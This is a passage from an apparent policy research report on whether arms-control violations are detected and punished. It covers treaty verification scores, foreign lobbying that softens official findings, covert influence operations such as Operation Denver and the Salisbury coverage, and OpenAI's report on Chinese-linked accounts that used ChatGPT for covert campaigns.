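| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, 1991) | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
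| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention has a low score despite the danger of the weapons, while Open Skies, which limits no weapons, scores above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these scores more than danger does. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict terms from the other, while agreements among many states were weaker even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The transparency–security trade-off is another possible explanation for the Biological Weapons Convention's low score, because inspectors would need to enter ordinary laboratories and factories to find anything.

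The scores come from a two-day research event, and the weights reflect the team's own judgement, although readers can change them with an online tool. The 31 agreements are a small share of those that states have made. More importantly, the score measures what a treaty provides for, which only partly determines the chance of detection. The INF Treaty scores highly, but its inspections had ended before Russia began testing the missile that the treaty banned, and Russia stopped New START's inspections by refusing them.

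### Why sign with a likely cheat?

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that a government that expects a rival to cheat will sometimes sign an agreement if events make it less sure of that expectation. She traces much of this doubt to political upheaval inside the rival state. A new leader or serious unrest makes old assumptions about that state less reliable. She collected about 225 arms control agreements going back to 1713 and combined statistical analysis with case studies.

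The effect of doubt depends on what a government believed before. A government that trusted the other side may have relied on an informal understanding, and doubt leads it to hedge by putting the deal in writing, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports. A government that expected deception had no deal, and doubting that expectation gives it a reason to risk one, but only with intrusive monitoring.

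Suppose an agreement is worth +10 to a government if its partner is honest and −10 if its partner cheats. Inspections reduce the agreement's value by 2 in either case, but they also cut the loss from cheating to 4. If the chance of cheating is 90 per cent, the agreement is worth −8 without inspections and −4.6 with them, so the government refuses it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the agreement is worth zero without inspections and +1 with them, so the government signs an agreement with inspections despite the even odds of cheating.

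Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. The two countries signed the treaty in December. The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. A memorandum from late 1986 noted Reagan's political troubles at home, and Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether American policy was changing.

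Upheaval can change what a government wants as well as what its rivals know about it. Mikhail Gorbachev made Soviet policy harder to predict, but he also wanted agreements more than his predecessors had. A treaty signed under him fits both Vaynman's theory and the simpler view that states reach agreements when both want them. Her argument is still a useful warning against assuming that states trust each other because they signed a treaty.

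### Do any of these studies measure beliefs?

| Work | Mainly concerns | Beliefs it documents |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Response | Some leaders' views, in case studies |
| Kaplow, on track records | Other states' compliance, and how far monitoring reveals it | Some Japanese officials' views |
| Kaplow, on enforcement | Response | None directly |
| Carnegie and Carson | Response, including the choice to publish | American officials' views of what exposure would do |
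| Wan and colleagues | Detection | None |
| Vaynman | Doubts about a rival, and the monitoring states choose | Some negotiators' views, in case studies |

None of these studies directly measures, across many states, how likely would-be violators thought they were to be detected or punished. Carnegie and Carson come closest to measuring beliefs, but the beliefs are those of the government that would have to respond. Miller's statistics show governments behaving as if they feared sanctions. His finding that some had underestimated the threat is more direct evidence of what they believed, but it rests on a few cases.

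Research has also paid more attention to punishment than to detection. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that this focus is incomplete, because neither the NPT nor the IAEA is designed or empowered to enforce anything.

Even with many more cases, it would be hard to tell from statistics on who cheats whether states expect violations to go undetected or to be ignored. A government that sees a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 40 per cent chance of punishment after detection expects a 36 per cent chance of being punished. A government that reverses those two figures expects the same. If their stakes are the same, both will make the same choice, and observers won't be able to tell from their conduct which of them better sensors would deter.

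## Does lobbying by foreign governments soften findings and responses?

A government that expects others to notice its violation can still try to influence what they say and do about it. **Foreign lobbying** means open or registered efforts by a government, or agents it pays, to change another government's decisions. Governments use the same methods on international organisations, including ones that inspect or rate them. (Covert campaigns, in which the sponsor hides its part, are a separate matter.)

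The political scientists Pevehouse and Vabulas describe foreign lobbying in Washington as at least a half-billion-dollar industry since 2017. They estimate that foreign interests, which include companies as well as governments, account for more than one in every seven dollars spent on lobbying the United States.

### Where can a government apply pressure?

An accusation must usually pass through three groups before anyone is punished. First, inspectors or embassy staff gather the evidence. The accused government can give them favourable facts, dispute their methods, or remind their managers who funds the organisation. Senior officials, such as those at the US State Department who judge treaty compliance, then decide whether to call the conduct a violation. A lobbyist can tell them it is ambiguous, minor or already being corrected. Finally, a legislature or an international council decides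 on the response, and its members may have trade, aid or investment to lose.

Small effects of lobbying at each stage can together lead a government to cheat. In the earlier example, a government gained 100 by cheating and lost 200 if punished, so it complied if its chance of punishment was above one third. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that inspectors find the evidence, an 80 per cent chance that officials then declare a violation, and a 75 per cent chance that the council then acts. Its chance of punishment is 54 per cent. If lobbying reduces any one of these figures by a fifth, the chance falls to 43 per cent and the government still complies. If it reduces all three by a fifth, the chance falls to 28 per cent and the government cheats.

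Some lobbying corrects mistakes. A wrongly accused government has good reason to argue its case, and a milder report may be more accurate. To show that lobbying distorts findings, researchers need an independent measure of what the findings should have been.

### Milder human rights reports

The State Department's annual report on human rights in each country is the closest parallel to a treaty compliance report for which the effect of lobbying has been measured. It also judges foreign governments on mixed evidence, and it can affect aid, trade and sanctions. Embassy staff write the first drafts, officials in Washington edit them, and members of Congress send letters to try to influence the result, so a lobbyist has many people to approach.

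Pevehouse and Vabulas (2019), in *Nudging the Needle*, compared these reports with lobbying records from 1976 to 2012. The records are filed under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and report what they do, unless an exemption applies (Mondaq, *FARA's Future*). Pevehouse and Vabulas counted only contracts with governments. All but nine of the 132 countries in their main analysis hired a lobbying firm at least once.

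The study used Amnesty International's annual reports as the independent measure. An existing data set scores Amnesty's and the State Department's reports on the same five-point scale of repression, so the study could identify when the State Department was milder than Amnesty about the same country in the same year. When a government's number of lobbying contracts was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, a milder State Department report was almost 25 per cent more likely. For lobbying expenditure, the increase was about 15 per cent. Judging by the coefficients, these are relative increases, so the increase for contracts would raise a 20 per cent chance to roughly 25 per cent. The effect on changes in the State Department's own score over time was smaller, around 5 per cent.

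A government may hire lobbyists in reaction to reports about it, which makes it hard to tell whether lobbying softens the reports. Pevehouse and Vabulas therefore matched each year's lobbying with the following year's report. They compared each country with itself over time, and controlled for Amnesty's current rating and for the country's wealth, type of government, alliance with the United States and American aid. They also jointly estimated which governments hire lobbyists and which get milder reports. Amnesty's rating of a country did not significantly predict whether its government would hire a lobbyist the next year, and the main result held.

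These checks don't fully rule out a third cause. A government seeking closer relations with Washington may hire lobbyists at a time when American officials have their own reasons to go easy on it. A one-year delay doesn't remove this possibility, because relations can keep improving for years.

Chad, an example Pevehouse and Vabulas use, shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying softened a report. In 1995 its government paid a firm about $96,000 for work that included arranging meetings with officials, journalists and human rights groups during the president's visit to the United Nations. The State Department's score for Chad, which had been 4 for many years, improved to 2 in 1996, while Amnesty's stayed at 4. The State Department emphasised the government's efforts to stop abuses by soldiers, while Amnesty described widespread torture and dozens of unlawful killings. But Chad had also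 adopted constitutional reforms in 1996 and appointed a new minister to reform the army, so American officials had some real changes to report. Pevehouse and Vabulas found no direct evidence that the meetings altered the text.

The study is good evidence that lobbying is correlated with milder wording and ratings, but it does not measure whether the governments that lobbied escaped penalties. Its results probably apply better to some arms violations than to others. The drafters of a human rights report summarise thousands of events and can choose which to stress. A lobbyist would have less room to influence a finding on whether a radar faces inward than one on whether a laboratory's research is defensive.

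Hiring a lobbyist does not show that a government expects leniency. Some evidence suggests that governments hired more lobbyists when their rivals did, and they may simply have wanted to make sure their side was heard too.

### China's place in the "Doing Business" ranking

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank was ranking its own members, who supply its capital. After staff reported irregularities, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes in unusual detail how a finding can change between the first draft and publication.

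China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and his colleagues that the ranking did not reflect China's reforms. The Bank was then asking its members for more capital and needed China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, told the investigators that contacts with Bank staff seemed to have convinced Chinese officials that the next ranking would be better. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th.

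Kim's aides asked the staff to calculate China's position with Hong Kong's data included, which would have moved it up to 70th. Georgieva rejected this for political reasons. The staff then considered using only the better of the scores for Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. A small group instead changed three pieces of data, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes, and China ranked 78th again. The group had looked for data that were open to "reasonable question" and that it could change with as little effect as possible on the rest of the report. One of the three depended on a Chinese law on secured loans, and experts disagreed about the law's effect.

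A manager who wants a milder finding can ask inspectors to resolve a few doubts in one direction, without anyone inventing a fact. This would be hard to spot in a treaty compliance report, because inspectors constantly have to make judgements that experts disagree about.

Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and senior aides to Kim had pressured the staff. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, and they said explicitly that they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of inappropriate conduct. China's complaints are well documented, but there is no documented Chinese request to alter the data. The Bank's managers had their own reason to please China. An inspectorate that depends on a powerful member's money could likewise soften a finding without the member asking.

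In the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score, which moved it past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi officials had complained about the previous edition, and the Saudi government was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the report measured. One of the changes also altered the data for the United Arab Emirates, which has a similar tax system, but not its ranking. Fear of manipulation can distort a finding too. Azerbaijan's score went down when Simeon Djankov, the director responsible, had three of its reforms left out, even though his team had confirmed most of the country's results. He suspected its government of influencing the businesspeople who supplied the data.

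The people accused disputed much of this. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation* that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Kim told the investigators that he gave every complaining country the same answer, and that his aides may have misread his wish to be kept informed. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition and defended his decision on Azerbaijan. He said that two officials in the Bank's Middle East department had prompted the Saudi change, but the officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. The investigators found the staff's account more credible than Djankov's denials about the 2018 edition and Georgieva's denial that she had brought him in, partly because emails and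 building records contradicted those denials.

The World Bank cancelled its *Doing Business* report, according to Associated Press' *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021). The data manipulation had taken years to expose. Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained* says that Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, questioned the rankings in January 2018 and resigned 12 days after his first accusations. The matter faded until someone on the *Doing Business* team came forward in 2020.

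Machen and colleagues recommended independent audits, tighter control of draft rankings and publication of the underlying data. An arms inspectorate could adopt the first two, but it often could not publish its data, because states admit inspectors on the understanding that they will keep what they see confidential. The transparency–security trade-off therefore makes it harder both for inspectors to gain access and for outsiders to discover that someone has softened a finding.

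### Votes on violations

Neither the human rights study nor the *Doing Business* investigation traces a softened finding to a later vote on punishment. Voting records from the main arms bodies cannot show on their own whether lobbying influenced a vote, because they do not record governments' reasons.

Russia would probably have used its vetoes to protect Syria no matter how little Syria lobbied. It is less clear why Western diplomats had trouble assembling a majority against Iran on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iranian lobbying may have contributed, but members' trade with Iran or their fear of what a formal finding would lead to may have as well.

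Stronger evidence would show that members changed their positions after being offered aid or investment, while similar members that were offered nothing kept theirs. Even then, the offers might not have caused the change, because they might have gone to governments that were already wavering.

### The Emirates and AI chips

American export controls require sellers to get a licence before shipping the most advanced AI chips to many countries, partly to keep the chips from reaching China. The UAE's campaign for chips shows how a foreign government can try to loosen a security restriction on AI, although these controls are one country's own rules and asking for an exemption doesn't violate them.

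On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a category of countries with much freer access to sensitive American technology. It also let the UAE government and certain companies receive AI chips there without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support for American operations against Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion of technology.

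Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for years for access to US AI chips, and that previous administrations had feared leaks to China. A Wall Street Journal report, carried as Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, traced the campaign to the last two years of the Biden administration. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls the country's main AI company, G42, led it. After the war with Iran began, Emirati officials approached the White House directly and pointed out that India had received better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner. People familiar with the talks said the White House was more receptive this time.

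Several other things had changed by then. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and had been negotiating over security. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported a State Department statement that tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* suggested that American officials probably wanted to get stalled AI investments moving again.

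In a private deal four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by Trump's family. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or the company's executives.

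The concession had many possible causes, so nobody can say how much the lobbying achieved. Years of lobbying had failed to win this access before the war, which suggests that military help, money or a friendlier administration mattered more. Emirati officials had also lobbied Washington against starting the war, without success. The White House wanted to reward an ally, and lobbying may still have influenced the form and timing of the concession by making clear what the Emiratis wanted.

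Critics say that the administration overrode its own experts. In a letter released through the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited a Politico report that Commerce staff had warned the technology could reach China. The Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove complained in a letter that the department had given no evidence that the risk had fallen. Both accounts come from opponents, but if Politico's report is right, the staff's superiors left the assessment intact and decided against it, whereas the World Bank's managers had the assessment itself changed. Better protection for inspectors would help in a case like the Bank's but would do little when political leaders read an accurate warning and set it aside.

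Concessions of this kind can also weaken monitoring. A licence application lets officials ask who is buying the goods and why. Warren noted that the UAE's new status allows exporters to ship certain sensitive items there without applications or end-use documents. Without these records, diversion may be harder to detect.

#### What public registers miss

The UAE campaign would be hard to study with Pevehouse and Vabulas's method, which counts hired lobbyists and so misses a national security adviser who makes his own case to the White House. He also controls G42, which makes it harder to separate the government's lobbying from the company's.

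Companies also lobby for themselves, and some of this lobbying is never registered because FARA exempts certain legal and commercial work. Reuters' *Former US Official's Work for Chinese Client Stirs Concern Over Disclosure Loopholes* describes how the Chinese drone maker DJI had Loretta Lynch, a former US attorney general, write to the Pentagon asking it to remove the company from a list of Chinese military companies. The letter shows DJI defending its own interests, but doesn't show that Beijing was behind the request. The Pentagon kept DJI on the list at the next update.

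Enforcement of the registration rules has varied too. According to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025*, the Justice Department told prosecutors in early 2025 to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. By the autumn of 2026 the department was signalling a tougher approach. Changes in the number of registered contracts may therefore reflect enforcement as much as lobbying.

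#### A privilege with an expiry date

The Emirates' success is less complete than the July announcement made it look. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that G42's licence-free status ends in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or the Commerce Department renews its approval. Export control experts told the outlet they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a broader chip rule the department issued in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions involving only preapproved entities.

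The expiry date makes it easier for Washington to respond if it finds that G42 has diverted chips. Iklé worried that democracies would fail to sustain burdensome responses, but here officials could impose a serious penalty by declining to renew the approval. The Emirates could still lobby for renewal by offering the same investments and military cooperation.

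## Do covert influence operations change how violations are judged?

The Emirati officials who asked for AI chips spoke for their own government. A government can also try to change how others judge its conduct through an **influence operation**, a campaign to shape opinion or decisions abroad in which the sponsor hides its role. Governments usually combine such operations with open propaganda, and in several well-known cases ambassadors and state broadcasters did more of the campaigning than covert agents did.

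### How could an operation protect a violator?

An influence operation seldom prevents detection. It helps a violator mainly by reducing q, the chance of a serious response once others have noticed the violation. The violator can offer innocent explanations for the evidence, so that a cautious government waits for more. It can accuse its accuser of the same offence, which lets other countries treat the two charges as equal and stay out of the dispute. It can also target the public that would bear the cost of a response, for instance by telling voters that sanctions will raise their heating bills.

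Discrediting inspectors can reduce support for sanctions even if nobody believes the violator. Suppose a government will support sanctions only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that a violation took place, and it starts out 50 per cent sure. It thinks inspectors report 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of innocent states. When they report a violation, it becomes 90 per cent sure and supports sanctions. Now suppose a campaign offers no evidence about the violation but persuades the government that the inspectors are under political pressure and would accuse 30 per cent of innocent states. The same report then leaves it only 75 per cent sure (0.9/1.2), so it refuses to support sanctions.

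It is hard to establish whether real campaigns achieve this. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, separates effort (what the sponsor did), exposure (how many people it reached) and effect (whether it changed what they thought or did). CREST says "estimating" because the available data and methods are too imprecise to measure effects. Researchers can count posts and shares fairly easily. But a violator mostly needs to influence the officials who will decide on a response, and the number of shares is poor evidence of what those officials think.

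### AIDS and the Soviet germ weapons

In July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, an outlet for KGB disinformation, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. The letter claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS in germ-weapons experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland. At the time, the Soviet Union was running a secret germ-weapons programme, and the United States was accusing it of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" charges).

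The campaign's aims are unusually well documented. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* published a September 1985 telegram in which the KGB told Bulgarian intelligence that it wanted people abroad to blame AIDS on secret American weapons experiments. A year later the Stasi, the East German security service, wrote that it also wanted to strengthen anti-American feeling and cause political controversy in the United States.

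Neither service listed protecting the Soviet programme among its aims. *KGB spread biowarfare rumors*, a news report on declassified CIA papers, describes the campaign as apparent retaliation for the Yellow Rain charges. The timing fits, and the KGB was accusing the United States of violating a convention the Soviet Union was itself violating. But the Soviet programme was so secret that the officers who wrote the telegrams may not have known about it.

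Few newspapers picked up the story at first, and most that did were pro-communist or small papers in the Third World, according to a Los Angeles Times (1987) article. Soviet media republished the claims at least five times in the spring of 1986, apparently to make them more credible. That summer someone distributed a brochure by the Soviet–East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, which gave the theory a scientific appearance. The Stasi claimed to have helped copy and circulate the brochure, although Segal always said he had begun his research on his own initiative. According to the CIA papers, the claim eventually appeared in more than 200 publications, in 25 languages and over 80 countries.

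The KGB, which was responsible for the campaign, told the Bulgarians in 1987 that their joint effort had spread the story widely. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), the historian Douglas Selvage explains why it is hard to say how many people the KGB convinced, as opposed to reached. Some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the virus in 1983, and some Black Americans reached similar conclusions, partly because of real abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The KGB took up these theories and added Fort Detrick. American conspiracy theorists then cited texts associated with the KGB, and the KGB cited the theorists in turn.

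The most serious consequences were medical. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick, and his government delayed effective treatment. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. Any effect on how governments judged Soviet violations is much harder to find. Many governments doubted the Yellow Rain charges, but they had good reason to, since scientists found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings. The United States also kept protesting about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

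The campaign also hurt Moscow. The Reagan administration set up a working group to expose Soviet disinformation, and Selvage thinks the resulting backlash helped discredit Soviet propaganda agencies and put pressure on Moscow to limit its activities. Moscow dropped the AIDS campaign in 1988, when the United States was refusing to cooperate on AIDS research and the disease was spreading in the Soviet Union. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role.

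### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, passers-by in Salisbury, England, found Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, slumped on a bench with his daughter. Someone had poisoned them with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia denied responsibility.

In *Weaponising news*, Ramsay and Robertshaw studied what the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik published in English over the next four weeks. They found 735 articles containing 138 separate explanations of the poisoning and its aftermath, many of them contradictory. After Prime Minister Theresa May named the poison on 12 March, the outlets ran a burst of articles disputing where Novichok came from and whether it existed. The coverage quoted 215 sources, including a "parallel commentariat" of columnists, fringe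 politicians and supposed experts. The most common arguments were that the West had rejected Russia's offers to cooperate, that nobody had proved Russian guilt, and that Western governments were acting out of hysteria and hatred of Russia.

*Weaponising news*, King's College London's summary of the study, counts 32 narratives that were about how Britain and its allies responded, so not all 138 were rival accounts of the crime. Analysts in the BBC's *Sergei Skripal and the Russian disinformation game* say the aim was to put out so many versions that nothing seemed to make sense. The contradictions fit that reading, since an outlet trying to prove Russia innocent would do better with one consistent story. But this is an inference from what the outlets published, and no Russian instruction comparable to the KGB telegrams is publicly known.

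RT and Sputnik are also openly Russian, so their articles were more propaganda than covert operation. Ramsay and Robertshaw found that pro-Russian explanations got into the British press most successfully when senior Russian officials openly made provocative statements, which British outlets reported as news.

The available evidence suggests that RT and Sputnik persuaded few people in Britain. Two Russians charged over the Novichok attack in Salisbury told RT that they had visited the city as tourists. Policy@Manchester (2019) found that over 70 per cent of social media comments on the interview doubted their claims, and that many commenters thought it discredited RT. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, however. When Novichok from the same attack poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury in summer 2018, *#PutinAtWar*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab,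 measured how widely each outlet's coverage spread. Articles on the subject drew more than 200,000 likes and shares in a week. RT and Sputnik accounted for 16,000 of these, or about 8 per cent, and the BBC for more than half.

In Russia, by contrast, only 3 per cent of people blamed their own intelligence services, according to The Moscow Times' *Only 3% of Russians Believe Moscow Was Behind Skripal Attack, Poll Says* (2018). State television probably contributed to this, although the poll cannot separate its influence from patriotism or from caution about what to tell a pollster. A government whose own people believe it innocent suffers less political damage when it is punished, so propaganda at home can reduce C, the loss from a response, even if it persuades nobody abroad.

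More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats within weeks, most of them relying on British intelligence that they could not fully check. The campaign therefore failed to prevent a response, but it may have had more effect on governments with less at stake. In April 2018 Russia asked the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, to approve a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. Some of the 17 may have found the evidence unclear, and others may have wanted to avoid offending either side.

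### Douma and the inspectors in The Hague

The OPCW had a second difficult case that April, the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Russian officials said rescue workers had staged the attack with British help. They later brought Syrian residents to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague to say there had been no gas attack.

In April 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught trying to get into the OPCW's computer network. It made this public in October. The expulsion came within days of the Douma attack, while the organisation was also dealing with the Salisbury poisoning. Russia said the men had been on a routine visit. The Dutch stopped them before they got in, so nobody knows what they would have done with the information. They might only have wanted to learn what the inspectors knew.

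American prosecutors suggested a more aggressive purpose in an indictment made public the same day. They charged the four men and three other Russian officers over a campaign against anti-doping agencies, alleging that the conspirators had stolen athletes' medical records and published them to discredit the officials who had exposed Russia's doping programme. If the allegation is true, Russian military intelligence had already tried to protect a violator by discrediting the people who monitor the rules. That would not prove that the officers had the same plan for the OPCW.

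Critics of the OPCW later obtained some internal OPCW papers without known help from Russia. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical at Douma, probably chlorine. Leaked documents then showed that one inspector doubted that the gas cylinders had fallen from the air. Russia repeatedly cited the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed the truth. An internal inquiry found that the two former inspectors behind the criticism had not seen all the evidence, and in January 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. A real disagreement among inspectors gave Russia better material than the story about rescue workers. Most large investigations produce some dissent, so an inspectorate that never explains how it settled it is easy to attack.

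Members of the convention did not turn against the OPCW. In June 2018, less than three months after Douma, they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. But nearly half of the members abstained or did not vote. In the UN Security Council, Russia could protect Syria with its veto whether or not anyone believed its account of Douma.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

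Russian media have repeatedly reused the AIDS story with a different disease or country. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Russian outlets suggested that the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa had engineered the virus to kill Africans. In 2018 they claimed that an American-funded laboratory in Georgia was testing biological weapons on local people. The US Defense Department had funded the laboratory to secure dangerous germs left over from the Soviet weapons programme.

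After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said that the United States had been developing biological weapons in laboratories there. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories for years to secure germs and detect outbreaks. The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia's claim about the Ukrainian laboratories may help it present such accusations as mutual, although the claim's more obvious purpose was to justify the war.

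Russia took its claims to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who met in September 2022 and failed to agree on a conclusion. In November it asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The request failed, but most of the council declined to reject the charge, and Russia had used a procedure that the convention's members might one day need for a serious complaint.

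Survey evidence from 19 countries suggests that such stories appeal mainly to people who are already inclined to believe them. In every country, people with a generally conspiratorial view of the world were more likely to believe Russia's justifications for the invasion. In several countries, people who got news from YouTube, Facebook or TikTok were also more likely to believe them, but the association was weaker. The survey cannot show that Russian messages changed anyone's mind, or that the people who believed them had any influence over their governments' votes.

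### Western operations

Democracies have also run covert campaigns, including the American deception about a secret germ-weapons programme. According to a 2024 Reuters investigation, the US military used fake social media accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to disparage China's vaccine in the Philippines and other countries. That campaign was unrelated to an arms agreement, but it gives other governments a reason to distrust American messages about health threats.

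Selvage warns that democratic governments weaken their own substantiated charges when they spread unfounded ones. His example in 2020 was the Trump administration's claim that Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The example is less clear now because in January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, though with low confidence. An accusation made for political reasons and on thin evidence can still turn out to be plausible, which also makes it hard for governments to judge a charge of cheating on an arms agreement.

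### Chinese accounts and American data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it had banned two groups of accounts that used the chatbot for covert campaigns about American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says both groups probably came from China. They wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through services that disguise a user's location.

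OpenAI thinks a social media team at a private Chinese technology company probably ran the first group for provincial government clients. Its members posed as Americans. They asked for comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts on the social network X posted the results next to genuine news stories. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad and wrote a plan for building believable Facebook personas.

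The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and what it called a drive for technological dominance. It asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI also connected the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had exposed ChatGPT users' data. Those accounts repeatedly shared the group's posts, and some of them quoted the same unrelated user's post within a few hours of the group's accounts doing so. None of the accounts making the false claim appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT.

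Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading further. OpenAI did not publish a separate rating for the data-centre campaign but found no meaningful spread there either.

#### How far can OpenAI's account be trusted?

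The evidence that the accounts were Chinese is stronger than the evidence that Beijing directed them. A contractor for a provincial government may be following national priorities or choosing topics to please its clients. Members of the second group used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese name for coordinated commenters. But OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Chinese officials have rejected earlier accusations that their government runs such networks.

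OpenAI also has a stake in the subject. It needs the data centres that the first group attacked, and the second group's network attacked OpenAI. The company describes AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership", and it benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with China. Most of its attribution depends on prompts and account records that only OpenAI can see, though outsiders can look at the posts on X. However, a company trying to exaggerate the threat would probably not have said that the campaigns failed.

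The complaints about electricity were real. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites a Harvard/MIT poll in which 32 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40 per cent supported them. In another poll, seven in ten respondents said Trump's tariffs had raised the prices they paid. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it. Politicians who dismiss opponents of data centres as dupes of China would be misusing the findings.

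OpenAI also cannot see operators who use other companies' models. It reported in February 2026 that China's covert operations emphasise Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, and it could not explain why these two groups had chosen ChatGPT. The people it caught may have been among the less careful operators.

#### The rare-earth precedent

OpenAI compares the attacks on its reputation with a Chinese campaign in 2022 against companies that mine or process rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates the industry. A network of fake accounts known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge criticised the Australian company Lynas over a processing plant it planned to build in Texas. It then targeted Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth after announcements about new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant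 concluded that the campaign was meant to damage China's competitors.

OpenAI notes that Chinese economic plans had named rare-earth materials as a priority before the first campaign and AI before the second. This is weak evidence that Beijing ordered the campaigns, because Chinese five-year plans name many industries.

The 2026 operations concerned AI infrastructure and trade. No AI treaty was in force for China to violate, and the operators were not defending any violation. A government that later broke an AI agreement could use similar fake citizens to complain about the cost of responding, but these campaigns give little reason to think anyone would pay attention.

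A violator might still count on such help, because the people who run an operation also tell their superiors how well it went. The KGB reported how widely the AIDS story had spread, and the contractor's staff used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. If leaders mistake reports of activity for evidence of influence, they may underestimate the chance of a response.

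## Would a violation of an AI agreement be detected?

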